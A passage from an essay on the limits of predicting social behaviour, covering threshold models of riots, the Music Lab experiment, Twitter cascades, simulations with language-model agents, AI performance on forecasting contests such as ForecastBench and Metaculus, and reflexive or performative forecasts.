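This is a good argument for Hibbard's kind of knowledge. A pollster who knew the average threshold, even to one decimal place, could not tell the two crowds apart, but a machine that knew each person could. However, it would have to know them almost without error. Suppose it believes that the thresholds run from 0 to 99, but each person independently has a 1% chance of a threshold one higher than it thinks. The riot reaches everyone only if nobody's threshold is higher, and the probability of that is

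0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a machine that was 99% certain about each person would have only a 37% chance of correctly predicting that all 100 would riot. Otherwise, the riot would stop at the first person the machine had misjudged, who could be anywhere in the sequence.

### When people's own inconsistency helps

Real people probably do not act at an exact threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, therefore let simulated people make mistakes, so that they sometimes joined too early, held back too long or dropped out. The average error rate was about 3%. These mistakes often made riots easier to predict.

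They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25, choosing a spread of thresholds at which small differences between groups matter most. Without mistakes, a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the others failed. When people made mistakes, all the riots eventually reached everyone, and the groups hardly differed after about 25 rounds, because people who joined too early filled the gaps at which a riot would otherwise have stopped. In groups of 1,000, the differences faded after only ten rounds.

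In crowds like these, a forecaster hardly needs to know the individuals, since the population's average and spread are enough. But Macy and Evtushenko found two kinds of group that stayed unpredictable. In groups of ten, there were too few mistakes to fill the gaps. In groups with too few people willing to go first, a riot began only if somebody started it by mistake. They suggest that such accidents may explain surprises like the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

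Some of the uncertainty in groups without enough instigators remained even when every simulated group had the same thresholds. A machine that knew every threshold could still have given only the odds of each outcome, unless it could also foresee who would make a mistake and when. Macy and Evtushenko also recall Granovetter's point that a finely balanced outcome can depend more on who sees whom than on what people want, so the machine would need to know both.

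These results are about models, and Granovetter did not test his model on real riots. To find out how much real outcomes depend on small accidents, researchers have to let the same events happen more than once.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Before he organised the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik ran an experiment with Dodds and Watts on a website called Music Lab, which they reported in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On the site, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most of the participants came from a website for teenagers.

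Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The computer assigned these visitors at random to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In the first of two runs, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

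They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, if a song gets 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences are 3, 6 and 9 points, so its unpredictability is their average, 6 points.

When people chose alone, two random halves gave the songs nearly the same shares. The worlds differed more when people could see the counts, and most when the songs were also ranked. The best songs, judged by the choices people made alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Almost any other result was possible, and songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

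No data gathered before the experiment could have predicted these differences, because the computer had not yet assigned anyone to a world. A forecaster would have had to make the same forecast for all eight. Suppose one song gets 8% of downloads in one world and 4% in another, while a second song gets 1% and 3%. The best forecast is each song's average, 6% and 2%. The squared errors add up to 10, compared with 26 for guessing the overall average of 4% every time, so the highest possible R² is

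1 − 10 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.62

The experiment does not quite support Salganik and colleagues' further conclusion that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds were alike statistically, but they contained different people who arrived in a different order. Once the computer had assigned the visitors, a machine with a good model of each one might have predicted who would download what, and how each download would affect the next visitor. It would also have had to know when each person would visit, which may have depended on how long a teenager's homework took that evening. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against exact forecasts made well in advance, but weaker evidence against short-term forecasts by a machine that follows people closely.

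Early accidents also lost some of their influence over time. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world of the Music Lab data. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the choices people made alone more closely than the earlier ones did. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from about 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. A song's eventual popularity may be easier to forecast than its early success.

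Other researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from copying. The ranked list also showed people the popular songs first. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites one experiment in which position mattered twice as much as social influence, and another, in a supervised computer lab, that found no social influence at all. Salganik and colleagues, however, expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising, critics and friends who talk to each other.

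### How far a message will travel

Twitter offered a test outside the laboratory, with far more data. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. Its models predicted how many times others would retweet each one, using only information available before it was posted. They were trained on the first three weeks of the month and made predictions for the last week.

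| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's content, topic and past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | about 0.2 |
| The user's past success as well | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The best earlier model had reached about 0.34, so more data and better methods had helped. But more than half of the variance was still unexplained, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the inputs combined. The content of the message hardly mattered, which suggests it is hard to use an idea's content to predict whether it will spread.

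Martin and colleagues then looked for the upper limit on prediction accuracy. They simulated a network of 7 million users in which a message starts with one user and passes to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They ran the simulation 8 billion times and asked how well a forecaster could predict each message's spread if they knew exactly where it started and how infectious it was.

If all messages were equally infectious, the highest possible R² was 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15% around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60. Martin and colleagues think it fell because more infectious messages sometimes spread very widely, and their reach varies most from one run to the next. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R². In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error grew from 20% to 30%.

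These ceilings do not apply directly to Hibbard's machine. The forecaster in the simulation knew the message and who started it, but nothing that distinguished one follower from another, because chance alone decided who passed the message on. Hibbard's machine was supposed to know, for example, that one woman shares anything about cycling and that her brother never shares anything. If such facts decide most retweets, a machine that knew them could do much better than 0.60, but not if people often share or ignore the same message depending on whether they happen to look at their phones.

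An older simulation shows how much can depend on detail. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, simulated people with thresholds like Granovetter's in three kinds of network. They started each cascade with a few people picked at random and tried to predict its size from facts known in advance. These facts explained 32% to 46% of the variance, depending on the network. But a fixed rule decided who would follow, so a forecaster who knew every threshold, every connection and who started the cascade could have calculated its size exactly. The unexplained variance, more than half in every network, therefore came from missing detail, as Hibbard would expect.

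Real networks have also changed since 2015. *MIDSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of how messages spread, objects that older models assume messages travel mainly along social links, whereas on today's platforms they travel through several channels. One is the platform's own recommendations, and the company running it has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows what it recommends to whom.

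### How the choice of task can flatter a forecast

Hofman and colleagues argued in *Science* that researchers need common standards for evaluating predictions. The Twitter study, which has three of the same authors, shows why. A forecaster can look much better or worse on the same messages depending on what counts as success:

- An easy threshold: fewer than 3% of the messages got ten or more retweets. A forecaster who says that no message will reach ten is right more than 97% of the time and has learned nothing about which ones will spread.
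- Peeking: many studies predict a message's final reach after watching its first hours. This works much better, because whatever is popular early tends to stay popular. A film's opening weekend is similarly a good guide to its total earnings.
- Averages: the earlier Twitter model with an R² of 0.34 for single messages had an R² of 0.98 when its authors compared average predictions with average results.

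A claim that AI can predict what will go viral therefore means little until we know which of these tasks it refers to. Hibbard's machine would be watching all the time, so it could always peek at how popular something already was. That would help a health ministry answer a false rumour before it reached most people, but not write a message that spreads, since the ministry could know that something is popular today without knowing what made it popular. Hofman and colleagues make the related argument that accurate predictions and understandable explanations complement each other, and that neither can replace the other.

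### Societies of AI agents

A forecaster who cannot calculate what a crowd will do might simulate the crowd instead. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes a program from the early decades of computing that simulated American presidential elections. Language models now let researchers build simulated people who read, talk and argue. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one simulation with 10,000 such agents, which became polarised much as human societies do.

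A resemblance of this kind is weak evidence, because a simulation can produce polarisation for the wrong reasons. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which many researchers check their simulations only by asking human judges whether the agents seem plausible or by comparing overall statistics. Agreement among agents can also mislead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine simulated farmers, planners and poor tenants who discuss flood insurance and all support the same subsidy, without anyone mentioning the people who might lose their homes. The agents may agree only because language models favour safe, moderate answers.

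A few researchers have compared simulated groups with real ones. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. The agents read the lyrics of 48 new songs and recommended the ones they liked, either alone or while seeing what earlier agents had recommended.

The agents copied one another far more than people had. The models shifted the songs' shares away from those that agents chose alone by an average of about nine times the human figure with the random order and four times with the ranked list. Their worlds also did not reliably correct themselves. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the ranked list. The comparison is rough, because the human visitors had listened to different songs and could choose how many to try. Each simulated population also ran on a single model, so its agents had the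 same biases, which could add up instead of cancelling out.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 open models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with published human results from five games. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pot. People typically start by paying in about half of their money and then pay less and less. Eight of 11 models came close to the human figure in the first round, but none matched it at the end. A forecaster of riots or fashions would need to predict how behaviour changes over time, which the models got wrong.

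Some results also depended on details that should not have mattered. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which two possible actions appeared, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. In another game, agents had to settle on a common name. They seemed to do so without negotiating because they all favoured the same names on the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, most models still agreed, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

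*Bias Cascade* (Yao, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a group's behaviour can be predicted from that of its members. It used language models to predict which way a change would push group behaviour in 30 classic social experiments, both by asking them directly and by simulating the situation with agents that each saw only their own surroundings. The direct predictions were often better. Small errors in what the agents did changed what other agents saw and did next, so the simulated group could behave wrongly even when individual actions looked right. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the classic experiments, which would help the direct predictions. Even so, the result suggests that current AI predicts group behaviour better from what people have written about groups than by simulating their members.

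Researchers have started to use harder comparisons. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform where agents read feeds of 40 posts, with extra or more prominent news in some feeds. It compares the effect of such a change with the result of a field experiment on real people. *MIDSim* compares its simulations with records of how messages spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. But both use events that had already happened, and none of these studies recorded a forecast of what a real group would do before the group acted.

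### Sealed forecasts for parallel worlds

Music Lab could provide such a test if the organisers knew the participants. They would recruit several thousand volunteers who had shared detailed records of their lives, and give an AI time to build a model of each. The volunteers would then enter 20 parallel worlds with the same new songs, jokes or political arguments. In each world, the AI would seal a forecast at three moments:

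- before the computer had assigned anyone to a world
- after the assignment, when the AI knew who was in each world and when they would arrive
- after the first 50 people had made their choices.

Differences between worlds would limit the accuracy of the earliest forecast, as in the example of the two songs. If knowledge of the volunteers then raised R² from 0.6 to 0.95 before anyone had chosen, Hibbard would be right that a machine can work out what a society does from knowledge of its members. If R² stayed at 0.6 until the AI had seen the first choices, its models of the volunteers would have added almost nothing, and its later success would come from seeing those choices. A second forecast, based only on the average tastes of each group, would show whether the AI needed to know the individuals.

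Downloading a song is a mild case because it carries no risk of arrest. With the consent of the people involved, researchers could also introduce a new farming method in a few hundred similar villages and ask the AI to predict where it would spread. In some villages, the method would probably spread once one respected farmer adopted it, while in others nobody might be willing to go second. An AI that could tell these villages apart in advance would have found the person with threshold 1, who adopts the method after one other farmer has.

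## Whether more capable AI forecasts social and political events better

Elections, wars and interest rates also result from the actions of many people, but forecasters usually predict them without modelling individuals. They check how often similar things have happened before, read the news and state a probability. These forecasts should keep improving as AI does if they are limited by a lack of intelligence, but if they are limited by chance, they should level off however capable the models become.

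### How well people forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research is the classic reason for low expectations of political forecasting. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average the experts were hardly more accurate, if at all, than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules.

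Social scientists have done little better at forecasting slow social trends. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by Grossmann and colleagues, describes two tournaments on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States. Teams received past data and made a forecast for each month of the coming year. The first tournament drew 86 teams, and the second, held six months later with newer data, drew 120. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple models, such as one that projects the historical average forward, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, came from several disciplines and used simple models based on past data.

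Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters each year. Sotala points out that they could forecast events much further ahead than the other participants, so the experts in Tetlock's first study had not reached the limit of what anyone could know. Superforecasters might not have reached it either, which is why researchers now compare AI with them.

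### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over questions. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it does not happen, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Chance puts a floor under the score. Suppose the best possible forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, and 70% of them happen. The average score will be

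0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A machine with "precise answers" in Hibbard's literal sense would score 0 on the same events. It would need information showing which 30% would not happen.

### ForecastBench

The most closely watched comparison of AI with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group. It asks only about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds:

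- Dataset questions: a program writes 250 of them from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices.
- Market questions: the other 250 come from sites where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The forecasters also see the site's own probability from ten days before their forecasts are due (the "market price").

The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who took part once, in July 2024. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the organisers adjust every score for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market's own squared error on each question from the forecaster's, average the differences, and add the market's average squared error on all market questions. They then convert the result into a Brier Index, in which 100 is perfect foresight and always saying 50% scores about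 50:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large about 41% of the time by chance. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

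AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table that counts only those questions. Dataset questions are easier for AI than market questions because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. Market questions more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

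### What the market price contributes

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a comparison with people who forecast once in 2024 is unfair. (Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts.) The superforecasters had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments in the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on the market price. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was given.

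Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, tested this suspicion by working out what a forecaster would score by copying the price. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price in the question | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
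| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Most of the models' accuracy on these questions thus came from the people who had set the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so it is fair to test them separately, and each then did significantly better than the price (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

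Copying market prices does not explain Cassi's score. Even a system that copied the latest price on the day its forecast was due would have scored only about 72.3. Good Judgment's objection is stronger against the other entries, and its complaint about the 2024 standard still applies to all of them. The superforecasters' result also rests on only 57 market questions.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, finds that two years of larger models did not change how much information the models added to a market price. If this unreviewed result is right, models have become better at using information already reflected in market prices but hardly better at finding information that prices leave out. The result may not apply to systems such as Cassi's, which adds searches and several rounds of analysis to its models.

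Some firms say they have beaten the market with their own money. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but with so many traders, some of those at the top will have been lucky. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that speed may also explain such returns, because an AI can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person needs hours for each. The AI would then be faster than good human forecasters, but its individual forecasts would be no better.

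### Contests against people

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the AI systems aren't compared with an old human standard. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. People had taken the first two places in the spring. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. In July, Metaculus's own forecasters had put the chance of an AI win that summer at 15%.

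The winner was Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that much of the skill now comes from general models that anyone can rent. But the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but has since changed his mind.

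Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means they did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score | Did the professionals lead significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
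| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer results, published in December, are the newest in this series. The professional team and the AI team performed almost equally well. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

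These contests are better evidence than studies that ask a model about past events as if they had not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus does not accept such studies as proof of parity, partly because information about the outcome often leaks into the test.

### Has progress reached a floor?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and so far it has not. They expected AI to come close to the best human forecasters and stop there, and it has come close. The critic who thought their prediction had already been proved wrong, or soon would be, was at least too early. Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 results. Alexander expects it to be roughly clear within a year whether AI is levelling off, and settled within two.

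The Metaculus results show no sign of a floor yet, because the AI team has only just drawn level with the professionals. Its gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck, but a single slow season would be weak evidence of a floor anyway. The AI team also fell further behind the professionals between late 2024 and mid-2025, then almost closed the gap by spring 2026.

A score relative to people could also stay near zero for years while forecasting improved, because human forecasters now use AI for much of their research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British start-up Mantic, treats his firm's AI as if it were another professional. ForecastBench's index doesn't show the trend directly either. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because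 the index is adjusted using the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

A better test is whether a newer system can divide up events that an older one could not tell apart. Suppose an older system gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.21, and its probabilities look exactly right. A newer system gives 50 of the same events a 90% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance, and 45 and 25 of them happen. Its score is

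0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17

The older system had stopped improving for a time before it reached the floor. If several generations of models, using different sources of data, all failed to divide the events any further, they would probably have reached a floor. This would never be certain, because a new kind of data might still divide the events, as Yan and Rahal argue about life outcomes.

Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting error is already close to its minimum. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly better than people in the next few years. He and his colleagues compared betting markets with very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found the markets barely more accurate. He adds that an actual superintelligence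 might do better than he expects of AI in the next few years.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, such as by using salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. The markets in Reeves's study beat a guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat it by about 0.13. People thus already predict geopolitics better than the sports results would suggest is possible, and Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform them.

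Alexander's estimates of how far the trend will go are very rough, and he calls the calculations behind them napkin maths. He supposes that AI might improve on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, or by as much as chess programs have improved on grandmasters. He then works out that if good forecasters put an event at 50% and it does happen, the best possible AI would on average have given it a probability between 54% and 62%. If the AI's probabilities were accurate, even the higher figure would lower the Brier score on questions those forecasters put at 50% only from 0.25 to about 0.19. So even if Alexander is right that the trend will continue, the result could be an AI that forecasts far better than any person but still can't predict such events with certainty.

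### What parity leaves out

The superforecasters' unadjusted Brier score on ForecastBench's market questions was 0.083. A gambler who knew the exact odds would get about the same score on bets with a 9% chance of winning. Matching the superforecasters therefore means estimating probabilities as well as they do, not knowing what will happen. AI's biggest effect has been on the price of a forecast. A team of superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas Alexander paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI's estimate of whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040. A machine could give such estimates for every town and every policy. That would be closer to Hibbard's picture in breadth than in precision.

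AI forecasters have also matched humans mainly on questions about the near future. Metaculus Cup questions cover about the next four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Riviere thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

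There is even less evidence on whether AI can predict what would happen if a government changed something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Even a correct answer may not show that one event causes the other. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, and voters could then wrongly blame the party for the slump. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which they cannot do with a country.

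AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, as have the best human forecasters. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this among their failures. Popper would have expected such errors, because the pace of AI progress depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. But one run of related mistakes is weak evidence, and the forecasters may simply have relied too much on how fast AI had progressed in the past.

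### Scores a year or more ahead

To settle this, a contest would have to ask the same questions one month, one year and three years before the answers are known. Prediction markets, teams of superforecasters and several generations of AI would forecast at each date, with each AI system forecasting once with the market price and once without it. Good Judgment has proposed a contest of this kind, with continual updating and questions from people who have real decisions to make. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the standard from 2024.

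Researchers could avoid waiting three years for each result by training a model only on text from before, say, 2010 and asking it to forecast the years since. They would have to keep every trace of later events out of the training data. They could compare its forecasts with market prices from the time, where markets existed.

The most informative scores are those for forecasts one and three years ahead. If each new generation of AI beats the markets by more than the last, even three years ahead, then human forecasters were far from the limit of what can be predicted, and a superintelligence might forecast politics much further ahead than anyone does now. But if new models keep improving at one month and score the same at three years, the extra intelligence is only helping them understand the present, and wars and elections three years away depend on things that no forecaster has yet found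 a way to foresee.

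## Whether a prediction holds once it is known and acted on

A machine that talked with everyone would greatly affect the events it predicted, because people would listen to it and its owner would act on its predictions. For example, Hibbard expected a nearly infallible investor to help make the stock market disappear. Forecasts entered in a contest, by contrast, hardly affect the wars and interest rates they concern.

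He does not say why, but a likely reason is that the machine's own trading would change the price. Suppose a share costs £100 today and the machine knows it will cost £110 next week. As the machine buys, sellers notice the demand and ask for more, and it keeps buying while the price is below £110. By evening the share costs £110. Next week's rise has already happened, so anyone who buys tomorrow hoping for a 10% gain gets nothing. Other investors would also learn that whoever sells to the machine loses money. If they could not tell when they were dealing with it, they might stop trading altogether.

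The forecast of a 10% rise is a reflexive prediction, meaning one that changes the outcome it predicts once people learn of it or someone acts on it.

### Share-price patterns after publication

Finance journals provide a small-scale test, because they regularly publish patterns in past share returns that readers can try to profit from. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such patterns from 80 studies, including the well-known one that shares in small companies have brought higher returns than shares in large ones. For each pattern, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares it predicted would do best and betting against the fifth it predicted would do worst.

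| Period | Average return |
|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.58% a month |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 26% lower |
| After publication | 58% lower |

The 26% fall before publication probably came mostly from luck. Researchers who search old data for patterns will find some that arose by chance, and these do not continue. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, since some investors may have read drafts and started trading early. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the patterns from the journals. Trading in those shares did increase after publication, and returns fell less for shares that were risky or hard to trade.

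Publication may matter less than this suggests. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios, without using any theory, and keep those that would have predicted returns in the same periods as the published patterns. After those periods, the published patterns kept 53% of their original returns and the computer's patterns kept 51%. But the strongest of the computer's patterns concerned the same things as the published research, such as how much a company invests, so investors who had read about those things could have traded on both.

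On either account, about half of the original return remained. Human investors have limited money and dislike risk, so they leave some profit unclaimed. A nearly infallible machine with a large fortune would probably leave much less.

### Forecasts that survive being announced

An opportunity for profit tends to disappear once investors know about it, because they compete for it. Other public forecasts can be correct even though people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how social scientists came to see this. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance and still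 be right. Their proofs require the reaction to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in what people do.

Suppose some voters like to back a winner, and support for a candidate depends on the share that a pollster announces:

support = 0.4 + 0.3 × announced share

If she announces 50%, support rises to 55% and she is wrong. To be right, she needs a share s that produces itself:

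s = 0.4 + 0.3s, so s = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57

If she announces 57%, then 57% will support the candidate. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. At least one exists whenever actual support varies continuously with the announced share. Actual support cannot be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%, so the two shares must be equal for some announcement from 0% to 100%.

To find the fixed point, the pollster has to know how strongly people react. If she thought the strength of the reaction was 0.2 when it was 0.3, she would announce 50% and be wrong by 5 points. This causal knowledge is unusual because it concerns the effect of her own announcement. A machine that had made thousands of public forecasts could learn how strongly people react by observing what happened after each one.

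Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If a machine that everyone trusts predicts that an uninsured bank will survive, customers leave their money there and it survives. If the machine predicts that the bank will fail, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails. Complete knowledge of the bank and its customers would therefore not settle which forecast to announce, so Hibbard's "precise answer" would be partly the machine's own choice.

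### Forecasts that cannot be true

When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that would come true once announced. For example, a bar might have 100 regulars who enjoy it only if no more than 60 people come. If the machine forecasts 60 or fewer, all 100 go, and if it forecasts more than 60, they all stay at home. Even if the machine knew each regular perfectly, no number it announced would come true.

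The machine could still be right on average by choosing its forecast at random. If it announces 60 on about 60.4% of nights and 61 on the others, the average forecast and the average attendance are both about 60.4. But it would be wrong every night, by either 40 people or 61. Perdomo proves that such a random forecast always exists, however abruptly people react, and that a computer can find it efficiently.

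Predictions that lead somebody to help can fail in the same way. Perdomo mentions schools where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a girl has a 40% chance of graduating without help and a 75% chance with it, and counsellors help every pupil whose forecast is below 50%. If the machine forecasts anything below 50%, she gets help and her chance becomes 75%, so the forecast is too low. If it forecasts 50% or more, she gets no help and her chance is 40%, so the forecast is too high.

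The machine could avoid the problem by giving the counsellor both figures, because "40% without help and 75% with it" is true whatever the counsellor does. To do that, it would have to work out how counselling would affect one particular girl, which is harder than estimating the average effect. For the bar, a newspaper has to print one forecast for everybody, but a machine that talks with each person separately could tell 60 regulars there is room for them and the other 40 that the bar is full. The machine could also avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret, as long as nobody acted on it.

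### Models that learn from their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this old problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts, which makes it reflexive in the sense used here. Their theory also covers people who change what a model can observe about them, as when loan applicants close old accounts because they have heard that the bank's model counts such accounts against applicants.

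Companies usually use a model, collect new data and retrain it, rather than calculating a fixed point in advance. If the pollster does this, she announces 50% and sees 55%, announces 55% and sees 56.5%, then announces 56.5% and sees just under 57%. Each error is 0.3 times the one before, so she soon gets very close to the fixed point without knowing the formula. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when its predictions fit the data they produce, so that retraining on that data would not change it.

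Retraining does not always lead to a forecast that holds once announced. Suppose many voters prefer to help the underdog, and a candidate's support is 1.25 − 1.5 × the announced share. A forecast of 50% would come true, but a pollster who announces 52% sees 47%, announces that and sees 54.5%, then announces that and sees 43%. Her errors grow each time. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which retraining settles on a stable forecast, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods that keep learning as data arrive will reach stability.

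A stable model can still be inaccurate, and according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), it may even be the least accurate choice available. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives the example of an event whose probability always differs from the announced forecast by one percentage point. It is one point higher if the forecaster announces 50% or less, and one point lower if she announces more. If she chooses at random between 50% and slightly more, she is right on average, but her Brier score is about 0.25, no better than that of someone who knows nothing. If she announces 0% instead, the event has a 1% chance of happening, and her Brier score improves to 0.01.

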